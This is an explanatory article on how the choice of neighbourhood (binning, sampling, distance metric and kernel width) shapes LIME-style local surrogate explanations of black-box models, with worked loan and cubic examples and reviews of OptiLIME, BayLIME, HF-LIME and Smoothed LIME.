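# How the choice of neighbourhood shapes local explanations of black-box models, and why Euclidean distance can mislead in high dimensions

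## What does a local surrogate explainer do, and where does the neighbourhood enter?

A local surrogate explainer is a program that explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by fitting a much simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. People use it on models they cannot read directly. For example, a bank might score loan applications with a random forest, which averages the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Nobody can follow that many trees to find out why one applicant got a low score. The explainer treats the forest as a black-box model, sending it inputs and reading its outputs without using its internal workings.

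The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In one example, they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not show. It put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

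LIME produced that list of words by trying altered versions of the post and giving each a weight. The choice of versions and weights defines the neighbourhood of the explanation.

### The objective

Suppose a bank has a model, f, that reads two features, income and debt, and returns a probability of approval. One application, the instance x, lists an income of 40 and a debt of 10 (in thousands), and f returns 0.70 for it. The explainer makes altered copies of x, called perturbations, runs f on each one, and fits a linear formula to the resulting probabilities. The formula is the local surrogate, g, and its coefficients are the explanation.

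The model f takes the raw input, a list of d numbers, while g takes an interpretable representation, a list of d′ zeros and ones that a person can make sense of. Each entry marks whether a certain word is present in a text, or whether a superpixel (a patch of adjoining, similar pixels) is visible in an image. The instance becomes a list of ones, x′, and a perturbation z′ has some zeros in it. Since f can only take complete inputs, the program must turn z′ back into a full input z, which often requires a reference value to fill the gaps, such as grey pixels in place of a hidden superpixel.

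Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) as the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here G is the family of simple models allowed, in their experiments the linear ones. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In their text and image explanations it acts as a cap: zero as long as g uses at most K components, infinite beyond that. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

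L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbations. Each contributes its squared error, multiplied by a weight π_x(z) that shrinks with its distance D from the instance:

π_x(z) = exp(−D² / (2σ²))

This function is the kernel, and σ is the kernel width. A perturbation at distance σ gets a weight of 0.61, one at 2σ gets 0.14, and one at 3σ gets 0.01. The 2016 paper writes the kernel without the 2, so its σ must be √2 times the σ here to give the same weights. The package that the same researchers released takes the square root of the paper's expression, which puts the 2 back.

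### One explanation worked by hand

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes step by step how LIME works on tabular data. With only two features, we can work through the procedure on paper.

The program first builds the representation by cutting each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. Suppose the applicant's income falls in the bin from 35 to 50 and the debt in the bin from 5 to 12. An entry of 1 then means "in the same bin as the applicant", and 0 means "in any other bin".

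To make a perturbation, the program picks one of each feature's four bins with equal probability and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. It then queries f. These queries take up the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds for 5,000 perturbations of an input to a 1,000-tree random forest, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

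Next comes the distance. The default is the Euclidean distance between z′ and the list of ones, which is the square root of the number of features that left their bin. The default width for two features is 0.75 × √2, or about 1.06, so 2σ² is 2.25. Five rows, with invented answers from f, might look like this:

| Row | Income | Debt | z′ | f(z) | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40 | 10 | (1, 1) | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
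| A | 38 | 30 | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.64 |
| B | 20 | 8 | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 |
| C | 90 | 7 | (0, 1) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.64 |
| E | 25 | 40 | (0, 0) | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

The surrogate has the form g = b₀ + b₁·(income in bin) + b₂·(debt in bin). Setting the derivatives of the weighted squared error to zero gives three equations:

3.33 b₀ + 1.64 b₁ + 2.28 b₂ = 1.765

1.64 b₀ + 1.64 b₁ + 1.00 b₂ = 0.892

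2.28 b₀ + 1.00 b₁ + 2.28 b₂ = 1.532

The numbers are weighted totals. For instance, 3.33 is the sum of all five weights, 1.64 is the weight of the rows where income stays in its bin, and 1.765 is the sum of each weight times its f(z). The solution is b₀ = 0.16, b₁ = 0.10 and b₂ = 0.47. The program would report that an income between 35 and 50 adds 0.10 to this applicant's chance of approval, and that a debt between 5 and 12 adds 0.47.

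The model depends on income more than the small income coefficient suggests. Row B, the applicant and row C have similar debts, and across them f rises from 0.40 to 0.70 to 0.90 as income rises. The coefficient is small because the representation codes incomes of 20 and 90 both as zero, and the model's outputs for those two rows average 0.65, barely less than the applicant's 0.70. Without row C, the same calculation gives 0.26 for income and 0.36 for debt. If all five rows are kept but weighted equally, the coefficients are 0.11 and 0.49, almost the same as with the kernel. In this small example, the representation and which rows happen to be sampled matter much more than the weighting.

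Unlike the calculation above, a real run first chooses which features to keep. The 2016 paper does this with Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the K remaining features by least squares. By default, the package adds features one at a time when the user asks for six or fewer, and otherwise takes those with the largest effects. It then fits a ridge regression, whose penalty slightly shrinks large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, argue that this penalty is negligible at the usual 5,000 perturbations. It would distort a fit to five rows, so the calculation above omits it.

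### Four choices that make the neighbourhood

People often speak of LIME's neighbourhood as if the kernel width alone set it. The worked case contains three other choices as well.

The representation determines which changes the explainer can test. If income is binned into quartiles, for example, no perturbation can raise it slightly. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, because the tone is in all of them.

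The sampling distribution determines where the program queries the black-box model. In the recipe above, this distribution is the same for every applicant, because every bin is equally likely regardless of the applicant's position. A later section covers what happens when most samples land far from the instance.

The distance ranks the perturbations from near to far, and the kernel width converts that ranking into weights.

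These choices act together. Let p(z) be the probability of drawing perturbation z. Over many draws, perturbations fall in each region in proportion to p, and each is weighted by π_x. The surrogate therefore minimises the squared error averaged over the product p(z)·π_x(z), which is the effective neighbourhood. A narrow kernel cannot bring in inputs that the program never draws, and a sampler that stays close to x can make a wide kernel harmless. KernelSHAP, a related method, also fits a weighted linear surrogate but uses weights chosen on other grounds.

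### Local fidelity and stability

Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation be locally faithful, meaning it must correspond to the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the instance. They add that a feature can matter a great deal across all inputs but hardly at all near one of them, or the reverse. Measuring local faithfulness requires specifying the vicinity. From here on, local fidelity means how closely g matches f on a stated region around x.

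The package returns one such number, the R² of the weighted fit, which is the share of the variation in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces (1 is perfect). For the five loan rows, R² is about 0.65. At the applicant's own position the surrogate gives 0.73 against f's 0.70, but it is off by 0.23 for row B and 0.27 for row C. A user who checked only the applicant's position would miss these larger errors. The program computes R² on the same perturbations and with the same weights as the fit, so it measures fit only within that neighbourhood, and R² values from different neighbourhoods are not directly comparable.

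An explanation is stable if it changes little when the random seed changes or the instance moves slightly. Removing row C took the income coefficient from 0.10 to 0.26, and a new seed can have a similar effect when there are few perturbations. The chapter *LIME* in an online textbook of interpretable machine learning reports, from its author's experience, that repeated runs can give different explanations. More perturbations help, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove for the text version that the coefficients settle around a fixed value as the number of perturbations grows. But the number their theorem requires is enormous, since it grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/σ²), which is exp(160) at the default width. They note that the guarantee becomes poor for long documents or small widths. Because the condition is only sufficient, actual runs may well settle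 much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that 5,000 perturbations are enough.

Garreau and von Luxburg find that, with many perturbations, the explanation in the tabular version depends only on which bins the instance occupies. Applicants with incomes of 36 and 49 and the same debt get the same coefficients, while one with an income of 51 may get completely different ones. The explanation therefore stays the same as the instance moves within a bin, even where f changes fast, so stability alone does not show fidelity.

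### Text, images and tables

LIME exists in three versions, and they differ in all four choices. The defaults of the Python package are as follows, with d′ for the number of words, superpixels or features:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zero in z′ means | word deleted | superpixel painted over | feature in another quartile bin |
| Sampling | a random number of deletions, then random words | each superpixel hidden with probability ½ | a random bin for each feature, then a value inside it |
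| Distance from the list of ones | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width σ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √d′ |
| Perturbations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Smallest possible weight | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

In the package, all three measure distance between lists of zeros and ones, not between the raw text, pixels or incomes. This is easy to miss because the 2016 paper writes the distance as D(x, z), between the full inputs.

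Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. If a perturbation of a text deletes s of its d′ distinct words, its distance from the list of ones is 1 − √(1 − s/d′). As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight therefore depends only on the number of deletions, so deleting "not" from a film review changes the weight as much as deleting "the". At the default width, a text that has lost half its distinct words has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters has a weight of 0.14.

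The image version uses the same formula with superpixels in place of words, but it samples differently. The text version spreads the number of deleted words evenly from one to all of them, while the image version hides each superpixel with probability one half, so nearly all its samples are about half hidden and have weights near 0.50. The program fills each hidden superpixel with its average colour unless the user picks another colour, while the 2016 paper used grey.

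In the tabular version, incomes of 51 and 500 are equally far from the applicant's 40, since both fall outside the bin containing 40. If the user switches binning off, the program draws each feature from a normal distribution around the training average (or, optionally, around the instance) and measures Euclidean distance between the rescaled feature values. Distance in this setting is closest to what most people imagine.

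### Which defaults are the real ones

Published accounts of these settings conflict. Papers give the tabular width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, as the square root of 0.75 times that number, or as plain 0.75. The LIME package's API reference and the comments in its source file, *lime tabular*, both give the first formula. With 12 features, the three widths are 2.6, 3.0 and 0.75, and a perturbation that has left the applicant's bin on all 12 features would get a weight of 0.41, 0.51 or 0.00002 respectively. A fixed width of 0.75 would make the method almost ignore distant perturbations. In the package, the width grows with the square root of the number of features, so the lowest weight any binned perturbation can receive is 0.41, whether there are 12 features or 1,000.

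Ribeiro and colleagues give L2 (Euclidean) distance as their example for images, but their package defaults to cosine distance. For text, the code uses a width of 25. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that the program first multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so this is equivalent to a width of 0.25 on the original scale.

Other software differs even more, so an explanation labelled "LIME, default settings" could have been computed in any of several ways. According to its manual, *Package 'lime'*, the R version defaults to Gower distance, which divides the difference on each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The textbook chapter weights an altered comment by the proportion of words it keeps, so a seven-word comment that loses one word gets 0.86, where the Python default gives 0.96. Xplique, a toolkit with its own implementation, uses Euclidean distance, a width of 45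 and only 150 perturbations.

None of the defaults is based on a derivation. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and the textbook chapter questions where the 0.75 comes from and calls the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem with tabular data. *LIME and Neighborhood* covers only tabular data because Kopper considers the choice particularly critical there. The width matters for images too. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around LIME's image explainer, sets the default width to 25, a hundred times the image explainer's own default. That width suits the text explainer, which scales up its distances. The image explainer uses unscaled cosine distances, which never exceed 1, so if the wrapper passes 25 on unchanged, every weight is at least 0.999 and an image with every superpixel painted over counts almost as much as the original.

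## How does the kernel width change the explanation?

Changing the kernel width can change a coefficient's size, reverse its sign or have no effect, depending on the model and on the rest of the neighbourhood. We start with a function of a single feature because we can calculate its best-fitting straight line exactly.

### A cubic with three different slopes

Suppose we want to explain the output of f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0. The curve climbs steeply to a peak of 2 at x = −1, falls through the origin to a trough of −2 at x = 1, then climbs again. The effective neighbourhood is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on 0 with standard deviation s, and the surrogate is a straight line, g = b₀ + b₁x.

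The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and f divided by the variance of x. Both x and f average zero here, so the slope is

b₁ = E[x·f(x)] / E[x²] = (E[x⁴] − 3E[x²]) / E[x²]

where E means the average over the neighbourhood. For this Gaussian, E[x²] is s² and E[x⁴] is 3s⁴, so

b₁ = (3s⁴ − 3s²) / s² = 3s² − 3

The same averages give the share of f's variation that the line reproduces: R² = 1 − 2s⁴ / (5s⁴ − 6s² + 3).

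| s | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +9 | 0.46 |

At s = 0.5, most of the neighbourhood lies on the falling stretch between the peak and the trough, and the slope is close to the derivative at 0, which is −3. This is the slope to use for predicting the effect of a small increase in x. At s = 2, much of the neighbourhood lies on the two rising arms, and the slope of +9 describes the broad trend that larger values of x go with larger outputs. At s = 1, the falling and rising parts cancel exactly, and the resulting coefficient of zero could lead a reader to conclude that x does not matter, even though f drops by 4 between x = −1 and x = 1.

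Each of these slopes is correct for its neighbourhood. It is the slope of the best-fitting line there, and it equals the average of the derivative, 3x² − 3, over that neighbourhood.

The value of s depends on both the kernel width σ and the spread of the perturbations. If the program draws perturbations from a Gaussian around 0 with standard deviation τ, then 1/s² = 1/σ² + 1/τ². With τ = 3, the three rows of the table correspond to kernel widths of 0.51, 1.06 and 2.68. With τ = 1, s cannot exceed 1, so no kernel width produces a positive slope.

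### When the width matters in tabular LIME

The default tabular version of LIME sorts each feature into bins, which changes how the kernel width affects the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach in this version as the number of perturbations grows. They assumed that f is bounded, the fit has no ridge penalty, and the instance lies within the range of the training data.

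Let B be the number of bins per feature, which is four by default. Let r = exp(−1/(2σ²)), the factor by which a perturbation's weight falls each time one more feature leaves the instance's bin. In terms of weighted averages, their formula for the coefficient of feature j is

b_j = [Bc / (Bc − 1)] · (M_j − M), where c = 1/B + (1 − 1/B)·r

Here M is the weighted average of f over all perturbations, and M_j is the weighted average over those that keep feature j in its bin. The formula for b_j simplifies to M_j minus the weighted average of f over the perturbations that move feature j out of its bin. For example, the coefficient for income is f's weighted average output when income stays in the applicant's bin, minus its weighted average output when income falls in any other bin.

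The kernel gives equal weight to all the bins that feature j could move to, so it can't affect that side of the comparison. It does affect how often the other features stay in their own bins while income varies. If f is additive (a sum of separate functions of each feature), the other features contribute the same amount to both averages and cancel out, so the width has no effect. Garreau and von Luxburg note that for linear models, the size of the coefficients does not depend on the width. Under default binning, LIME would also give the cubic above the same coefficient at every width.

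The width therefore matters only when features interact. Suppose the bank's model gives incomes in the applicant's bin an approval probability 0.30 higher than other incomes when debt is also in the applicant's bin, but 0.20 lower when debt is elsewhere. The income coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects. At a width of 0.5, samples with debt in the applicant's bin carry 71% of the total weight, and the coefficient is +0.16. At the default width for two features, 1.06, their share is 34% and the coefficient is −0.03. With no kernel, their share is 25% and the coefficient is −0.08.

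Garreau and von Luxburg found a reversal of this kind in a real dataset, the Wine data. They trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, and ran LIME 100 times at each width in a range, with 1,000 perturbations per run. The coefficient of the third feature changed sign as the width varied. They call this worrying because a user who trusted the output would think the feature had a positive influence at one width and a negative influence at another. They add that such a coefficient can be large enough to be among the top few shown to the user.

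### Very large and very small widths

As the width grows, every weight approaches 1, so the kernel stops affecting the explanation. The coefficient for feature j then approaches the unweighted average of f over samples where feature j is in its bin, minus the same average over the other samples. Garreau and von Luxburg observe that the default width is often large enough for this to be a good approximation. With 12 features, for example, the default width raises the share of weight on samples that keep a given feature in its bin from 25% under equal weights to only 26%.

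At the other extreme, as the width shrinks, the formula for b_j approaches f's average in the instance's own box (its combination of bins) minus f's average in the boxes that differ from it only in feature j. This difference is usually not zero. The paper nevertheless states that every coefficient tends to zero, and its Wine plots agree. For linear models, the paper's own result, which does not depend on the width, rules out a drift to zero.

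The zeros in the plots most likely come from the ridge penalty, which the experiments include but the theorem omits. When nearly all the weights are tiny, the penalty dominates the fit and shrinks the coefficients to zero. The next section examines this effect.

### Changing the bins instead of the width

For a linear model, changing the number of bins can shrink LIME's coefficients to almost zero, which changing the kernel width cannot do. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one prediction of a linear model with ten features, using training data spread evenly from −10 to 10, 5,000 perturbations and the default width. LIME returned clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins per feature, but all ten were close to zero with five.

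To see why, suppose f increases by 1 for each unit of x_j, and the instance has x_j = 1. With four bins, the instance falls between 0 and 5, where x_j averages 2.5. The average across the other three bins is −0.83, so the coefficient is the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the instance falls in the middle one, from −2 to 2, where x_j averages 0. The average across the other four bins is also 0, so the coefficient is 0 no matter how steep f is. Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the discretisation should not erase a meaningful feature from an explanation.

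Bins also limit how local the explanation can be. All instances in one box get the same coefficients, as the applicants with incomes of 36 and 49 did earlier, and a narrower kernel cannot give them different ones. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on the Wine data. They suggest using more, thinner bins or switching binning off.

The result for linear models also depends on how LIME measures distance. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had earlier analysed a version that keeps the bins but calculates the weights from the Euclidean distance between raw feature values. The test function was f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that do not affect f. At a width of 1, the coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although f depends equally strongly on both features. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ was zero while the coefficient for x₁ was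 not.

In that version the sampler and the kernel are both Gaussian, so their product is a Gaussian centred between the training average and the instance, at a point determined by the width. If the centre for some feature lands at the midpoint of the instance's bin, the weighted average of that feature is the same inside the bin as outside it, and its coefficient is zero. With raw distances, an unlucky choice of width could therefore hide an important feature from the explanation, even when the model is linear.

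### What a large width costs

Garreau and von Luxburg advise using a large width, which avoids the range where coefficients vanish or change sign. They consider LIME's default satisfactory.

A wider kernel also makes the explanation less local, as another of their experiments shows. They trained a regression tree on a function of two features that is flat except for one bump, then explained instances far from the bump. When an instance shared the bump's bin on the first feature, LIME gave that feature a large positive coefficient, even though the tree's output was flat around the instance. Their formula for a function that is non-zero in only one box gives the size of this effect. If an instance matches the box on the first feature but not the second, the first feature's coefficient is r times what it would be inside the box, and r is 64% at the package's default width.

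Garreau and von Luxburg describe such results as undesirable artefacts. They expect these artefacts to be less visible with many features, because instances then line up with a bump less often, and they suggest that a distance that uses more than the zeros and ones might help. Still, with a large width, the explanation gives a feature's average effect even where its nearby effect differs. The average effect may well be the wrong one for a bank officer who wants to know how this applicant could get a better score.

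### Setting the width through a fidelity target

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) let the user set how well the surrogate must fit, as an R² value, and then search for the widest kernel that achieves it, instead of recommending a particular width. They reason that a wider kernel makes the fit worse but repeated runs more consistent, so this choice gives the most stable explanation at the chosen fidelity.

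They tested this reasoning on a toy problem with one feature. They generated points from y = x·sin(x) + 10, kept 20 of them, and fitted a fifth-degree polynomial as the black-box model. They then ran LIME at many kernel widths and recorded R² and a stability index for each. The index ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far repeated runs agree on the coefficients. As the width increased, R² fell and the index rose, with some noise. They repeated the test on all the other points and found the same pattern.

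OptiLIME scores each candidate width by its R² up to a target. Above the target, the score is the target minus the excess, so it peaks where R² equals the target. Because R² is noisy, OptiLIME searches for the peak by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next width to try. On the toy problem, with a target of 0.9, the search settled on a width kw near 0.3. OptiLIME's kernel is exp(−D²/kw), so this corresponds to a σ of about 0.39.

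For a more realistic test, Visani and colleagues used NHANES I, a medical dataset with 79 features for 14,407 people, and a boosted-tree model of the risk of death over twenty years. They explained the predictions for two randomly chosen people, again with a target of 0.9. Each explanation took about two minutes on a laptop. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for the first person, who was 65, and 0.79 for the second, who was 49. The second person needed a narrower kernel, and the stability indices were lower. The researchers suggest that the model is probably more curved near that person.

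Two people are very little evidence for a method meant for clinical use. Their age effects are also hard to compare because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, so some of the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 could come from the difference in kernel width.

A more basic problem is that R² need not fall steadily as the kernel widens. For the cubic, it drops from nearly 1 to 0 at s = 1, then rises towards 0.6. This doesn't matter with a target of 0.9, for which the method would find s = 0.54 and a slope of −2.13. But if the user relaxed the target to 0.5, two neighbourhoods would meet it exactly, one at s = 0.74 with a slope of −1.35 and one at s = 2.33 with a slope of +13.35. Both would get the same OptiLIME score, although they give opposite explanations.

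Wider kernels do not always give more stable explanations either. Visani and colleagues base this link on a standard result in regression, that coefficients vary less when the inputs are more spread out. The result assumes errors of a fixed size, but a surrogate's errors come from the curvature of f and shrink in a small neighbourhood. If we draw 1,000 points directly from the cubic's neighbourhood, the standard error of the slope is 0.05 at s = 0.5 and 0.82 at s = 2, so the slope is much more stable in the narrower neighbourhood. In ordinary LIME, narrow kernels are unstable largely because the program samples widely and then gives most of the samples almost no weight.

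### Making the explanation less sensitive with a prior

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, try to make the choice of width matter less. They replace LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, in which the user supplies a prior: a guess at each coefficient and a number for how much confidence to place in the guesses. With one standardised feature and a kernel that gives all n perturbations the same weight w, the resulting coefficient is

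b = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · b_prior + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · b_data

where b_data is the ordinary estimate from the perturbations, λ is the strength of the prior, and α is higher the more closely the perturbations follow a straight line. The width affects b_data but not b_prior. If each gets half the weight, the gap between the explanations at two widths is halved.

The balance also depends on the kernel width, because narrowing the kernel reduces the average weight, w. In their tests of repeated runs, Zhao and colleagues set λ/α to 20 or 200. With the stronger prior and 1,000 perturbations, the prior contributes 29% of the coefficient if w is 0.5 and 95% if w is 0.01. With a very narrow kernel, the coefficient is therefore mostly the user's guess. LIME's ridge penalty works in the same way, with a guess of zero for every coefficient.

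Zhao and colleagues measured sensitivity to kernel width by drawing 5,000 random pairs of widths from a plausible range. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the widths, then took the median of these ratios. They used many perturbations, such as 1,000, to keep random variation between runs from affecting the result. BayLIME with an informative prior was clearly less sensitive than LIME, but with an uninformative prior it was about as sensitive.

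This result follows almost directly from the formula, since mixing any constant into an estimate makes it vary less. Whether the explanation also improves depends on the prior. In the sensitivity test, the priors were averages of earlier LIME explanations of similar instances, so they already depended on the kernel width used to produce those explanations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make BayLIME "consistently and robustly bad".

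Priors from an independent source look more promising. In a separate test of accuracy, Zhao and colleagues explained image classifiers with a planted backdoor, which lets a small patch in the image force a wrong answer. They took the prior from a tool that tries to locate such patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the explanation and the true patch rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one kind of backdoor, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another. The gains are modest, and the test did not vary the kernel width.

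### Does a more flexible surrogate tolerate a wider neighbourhood?

The slope of the line fitted to the cubic depends on s because a straight line can't follow a curve. A curved surrogate might fit well over a larger region and make the width less critical, but its shape has to suit the function. Adding a squared term to the cubic's surrogate doesn't change the fit, because the cubic has no symmetric part for that term to capture, so the slope is still 3s² − 3. Adding a cubed term gives a perfect fit at every width.

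Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared three surrogates for a neural network on eight tabular datasets: a linear model, a decision tree and a neural decision tree. The neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree, then replaces its abrupt splits with smooth transitions that training can adjust. It had the best fit on seven of the eight datasets. On California Housing, its R² was 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary tree and 0.30 for the linear model. The exception was Ames Housing, where the linear model fit best, with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the neural tree and 0.51 for the ordinary tree.

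The better fit came with some loss of stability. On the Digits data, the similarity between repeated explanations was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that is little help to a user who runs the program once and cannot tell which explanation they got. Their main comparison also keeps the neighbourhood fixed, so it provides only indirect evidence about the effect of kernel width.

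Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, did vary it. Their method, HF-LIME, builds its surrogate from hinge functions, which are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, so that their sum is a line with bends in it. It also draws perturbations directly from the Gaussian neighbourhood and does not reweight distant ones. An earlier method called LEMON samples in the same way but fits a straight surrogate, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the bends. Shrestha and colleagues tested both at six widths on five datasets with three kinds of black-box model. They report the root mean square error, the typical gap between the surrogate's output and the model's probability, over 50,000 fresh samples from the neighbourhood. These are their errors on the Wine data, which has 13 features:

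| Width σ | Random forest, LEMON | Random forest, HF-LIME | Neural network, LEMON | Neural network, HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

For the random forest, HF-LIME at a width of 1.0 has the same error as LEMON at 0.3, so the bends allow a neighbourhood about three times as wide for the same accuracy. The advantage can be small elsewhere. For a neural network on the Credit data at a width of 1.0, HF-LIME's error is 0.234 and LEMON's is 0.250. Across all the tests, HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's on average. The paper also reports a 65% reduction relative to LIME, but that figure combines the effects of the bends and the sampling.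 LEMON has a lower error than HF-LIME in two of the comparisons, one of them in the first row above, although Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME's error is always the lowest.

Even with bends, the error mostly grows with the width, but there are exceptions, so error alone is not a good basis for choosing a width. For a naive Bayes classifier on the Breast Cancer data, LEMON's error falls from 0.263 at a width of 1.0 to 0.001 at LIME's wider default. This is probably because, at the default width, almost all the samples fall where the classifier returns the same extreme probability, which any surrogate can reproduce.

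Even if a surrogate with bends fits better over a wide region, we still have to decide which slope to report. For the cubic, a surrogate with bends near −1 and 1 would have three slopes, and the middle one would describe the effect of small changes at x = 0. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges on a feature into a single contribution. The paper does not specify how, and adding them could mislead. For example, the straight line f(x) = x can be written as two mirrored hinges with coefficients +1 and −1, which sum to zero.

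## Does down-weighting distant samples make an explanation local?

Down-weighting distant samples makes an explanation only partly local. If most perturbations lie far from the instance, a wide kernel gives a neighbourhood centred away from it, and a narrow kernel leaves almost no data to fit.

### Where the neighbourhood is centred

Consider tabular LIME with binning switched off and a single feature. The program draws each perturbation z from a Gaussian with mean m and variance τ², by default those of the training data, and weights it by its distance from the instance x. The effective neighbourhood is the product of the two curves:

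p(z)·π_x(z) ∝ exp( −(z − m)²/(2τ²) − (z − x)²/(2σ²) )

Completing the square in z turns this into another Gaussian, with

mean = (σ²m + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²) and variance = σ²τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The centre is therefore a weighted average of m and x. The wider the kernel is compared with the spread of the samples, the closer the centre is to the training average.

Suppose m = 0, τ = 1, x = 3 and σ = 0.75, the default width for one feature. The neighbourhood is centred on 1.92, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 96% of the weight lies below the instance. The cubic from the previous section, f(x) = x³ − 3x, has a derivative of 24 at x = 3. The surrogate's slope is the average derivative over the neighbourhood, which is 9.1. A neighbourhood of the same size centred on 3 would give a slope of 25.1, so nearly all of the error comes from the shifted centre.

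The shift grows with the number of features because the default width grows with the square root of that number. The same formula applies to each feature, since the sampler and the kernel both treat features separately. With 13 features, as in the Wine data, σ² is 7.3, and the centre lies only 12% of the way from the training average to the instance. The standard deviation is 0.94, close to that of the training data. At these settings, the program fits nearly the same region for every instance. The package also offers an option to draw the perturbations around the instance, which sets m equal to x and removes the shift at every width.

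### What a narrow kernel leaves to fit

Narrowing the kernel also moves the centre towards the instance, but it leaves fewer samples with any real weight. The following table continues the example at x = 3, with 5,000 perturbations drawn around 0:

| Width σ | Centre | Slope without penalty | Effective number of samples | Slope with ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.92 | 9.1 | 406 | about 9 |
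| 0.25 | 2.82 | 21.1 | 28 | about 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 23.5 | 8 | about 1 |

The effective number of samples, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each sample, is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. At a width of 0.1, the slope without a penalty is nearly right on average, but it depends on about eight effective samples, so it would vary a lot between runs.

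The last column shows the effect of LIME's ridge penalty, which has a default strength of 1. With one feature, the penalty multiplies the slope by S/(S + 1), where S is the weighted sum of squared deviations from the weighted mean. S is about 61 at a width of 0.75 but only 0.06 at a width of 0.1, where LIME would report about 5% of the slope. No width in this example gives a slope above about 15, although the true derivative is 24.

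An instance far from the training average has fewer perturbations near it, so its explanation should be less stable. Gruber illustrates this in *LIME and Sampling* with the Boston Housing data, which has 12 numerical features. He trained a random forest and explained two points 100 times each: the average of the data, and an artificial outlier with the maximum value of every feature. The coefficients varied more for the outlier. Gruber thinks the shortage of nearby samples is the more likely cause, although the forest could also be less smooth near the outlier. The difference was barely visible in a similar comparison on bike rentals with only categorical features.

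### Drawing samples at the chosen scale

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) encountered the problem of small widths while explaining a random forest trained on the Wine data. They switched binning off and compared widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 100, using a kernel written without the factor of 2. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight was on the instance itself, and a single point can't determine a slope. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

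Smoothed LIME uses σ to decide where to sample and gives every sample the same weight. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the instance. For images, it partly fades each superpixel towards black instead of hiding it completely. The share of the original value that remains is drawn uniformly between 1 − σ and 1, so at σ = 0.1 every superpixel keeps at least 90%. Stabilized-LIME, which has the same abbreviation, is a different method that adjusts the number of perturbations until the results are stable.

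As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, the list of f's rates of change with respect to each feature. This is because a smooth function is nearly straight over a small enough region:

f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·u

A linear regression on small steps u therefore recovers ∇f(x). For the cubic at x = 3, sampling with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a slope of 24.03, and all 5,000 samples contribute equally.

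Smoothed LIME also has no ridge penalty, which matters at very small scales. With 5,000 samples and σ = 0.01, S would be 0.5, so a penalty of 1 would shrink the slope to a third of its unpenalised value even though every sample is close to the instance.

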